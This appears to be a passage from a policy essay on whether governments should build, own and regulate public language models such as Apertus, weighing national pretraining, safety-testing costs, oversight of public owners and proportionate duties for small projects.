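The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't train national language models from scratch. Such a model would almost certainly fall behind the best ones within months, and the country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. The same money could pay for datasets, software tools and research. The institute would prefer countries to adapt existing open models and train enough people to work with any model. It also wants governments to maintain the underlying software, and cites Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency as an example.

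Tan and colleagues reply that cheap access may not last, because a company can close its next model or change its licence. The Apertus team also has a different goal from the one the institute criticises. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, told EPFL that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A court or a newsroom may care more about knowing what went into a model than about having the most capable one.

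The institute is probably right that a country should adapt a foreign model if it would otherwise build a near-copy of its neighbour's. Adapting one saves most of the training cost, but the country gives up control over the original training data, where the most durable safeguards are applied. It also still has to spend about as much on safety. Ukraine is building its national model on Google's Gemma and will still need people to test the Ukrainian version and answer complaints about it. The institute's own plan includes evaluation and several years of steady funding, so it disagrees with the advocates of public AI mostly about who should do the pretraining.

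### Would duties push users towards less careful developers?

People can easily choose another model. In January 2026, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, according to Tan and colleagues, while OLMo 3, a fully open model of similar size from an American nonprofit, had 170,000. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Chinese models recently accounted for 50 to 60 percent of new open-model adoption. If safety duties delayed public models or made them more annoying to use, their share could shrink further, and more people would rely on developers who test less.

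A government can require testing before release and a response desk without burdening users, though both cost the developer money. Registration, long delays and excessive refusals do burden users, and a developer should have to show that they prevent enough harm to justify that burden. Strict rules for a weak public model would do little to stop criminals, who can already download more capable models.

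Safety work may also attract some users. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at the Basel news site Bajour, told EPFL that the newsroom chose Apertus partly because "we know what we're building on". One newsroom's choice is weak evidence about the wider market, but hospitals and courts have similar reasons to want a supplier who warns them about faults. Procurement rules could directly reward suppliers who do.

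### Who oversees a public owner?

A government that tests a model it owns has a conflict of interest. Tan and colleagues respond to the general worry that public bodies can be captured or inefficient by citing successes such as CERN, the internet and GPS. These examples show that public institutions can build excellent technology, but they provide little evidence about whether a public body would hold back its own product because an evaluator told it to.

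One relevant lesson from GPS is that a public owner can keep a misuse control for years even when it substantially burdens civilian users. Until 2000, the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons. Because the military operated the satellites, the control worked and could later be ended overnight.

Public ownership also brings checks that private companies don't face, such as national auditors, questions in parliament and freedom of information laws. These checks work slowly and mostly after the event, so they can't replace a legally independent evaluator in decisions about whether to publish a model.

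### Should small models carry the same duties?

Full duties would be out of proportion for many projects. *EngGPT2* puts the entire training cost of its model at about €500,000, so the low case above would cost twice that every year. A university team with a small grant would probably stop publishing.

Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, recommend looking at marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. Tse and colleagues also ask for this comparison. A short test should therefore be enough for hacking or weapons if it confirms that the model is weak in these areas, including after some hostile fine-tuning.

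Marginal risk is a worse guide to accidents. A wrong dose can harm a patient even if other models make the same mistake, and people may trust a model more because their government paid for it. Even a small team should therefore have a contact address, a list of current and withdrawn versions, and someone responsible for reading the messages. Half of one person's time would cost about €75,000 a year. Ten small projects could instead share the six-person desk for €90,000 each, which would also give them cover at night and during holidays.
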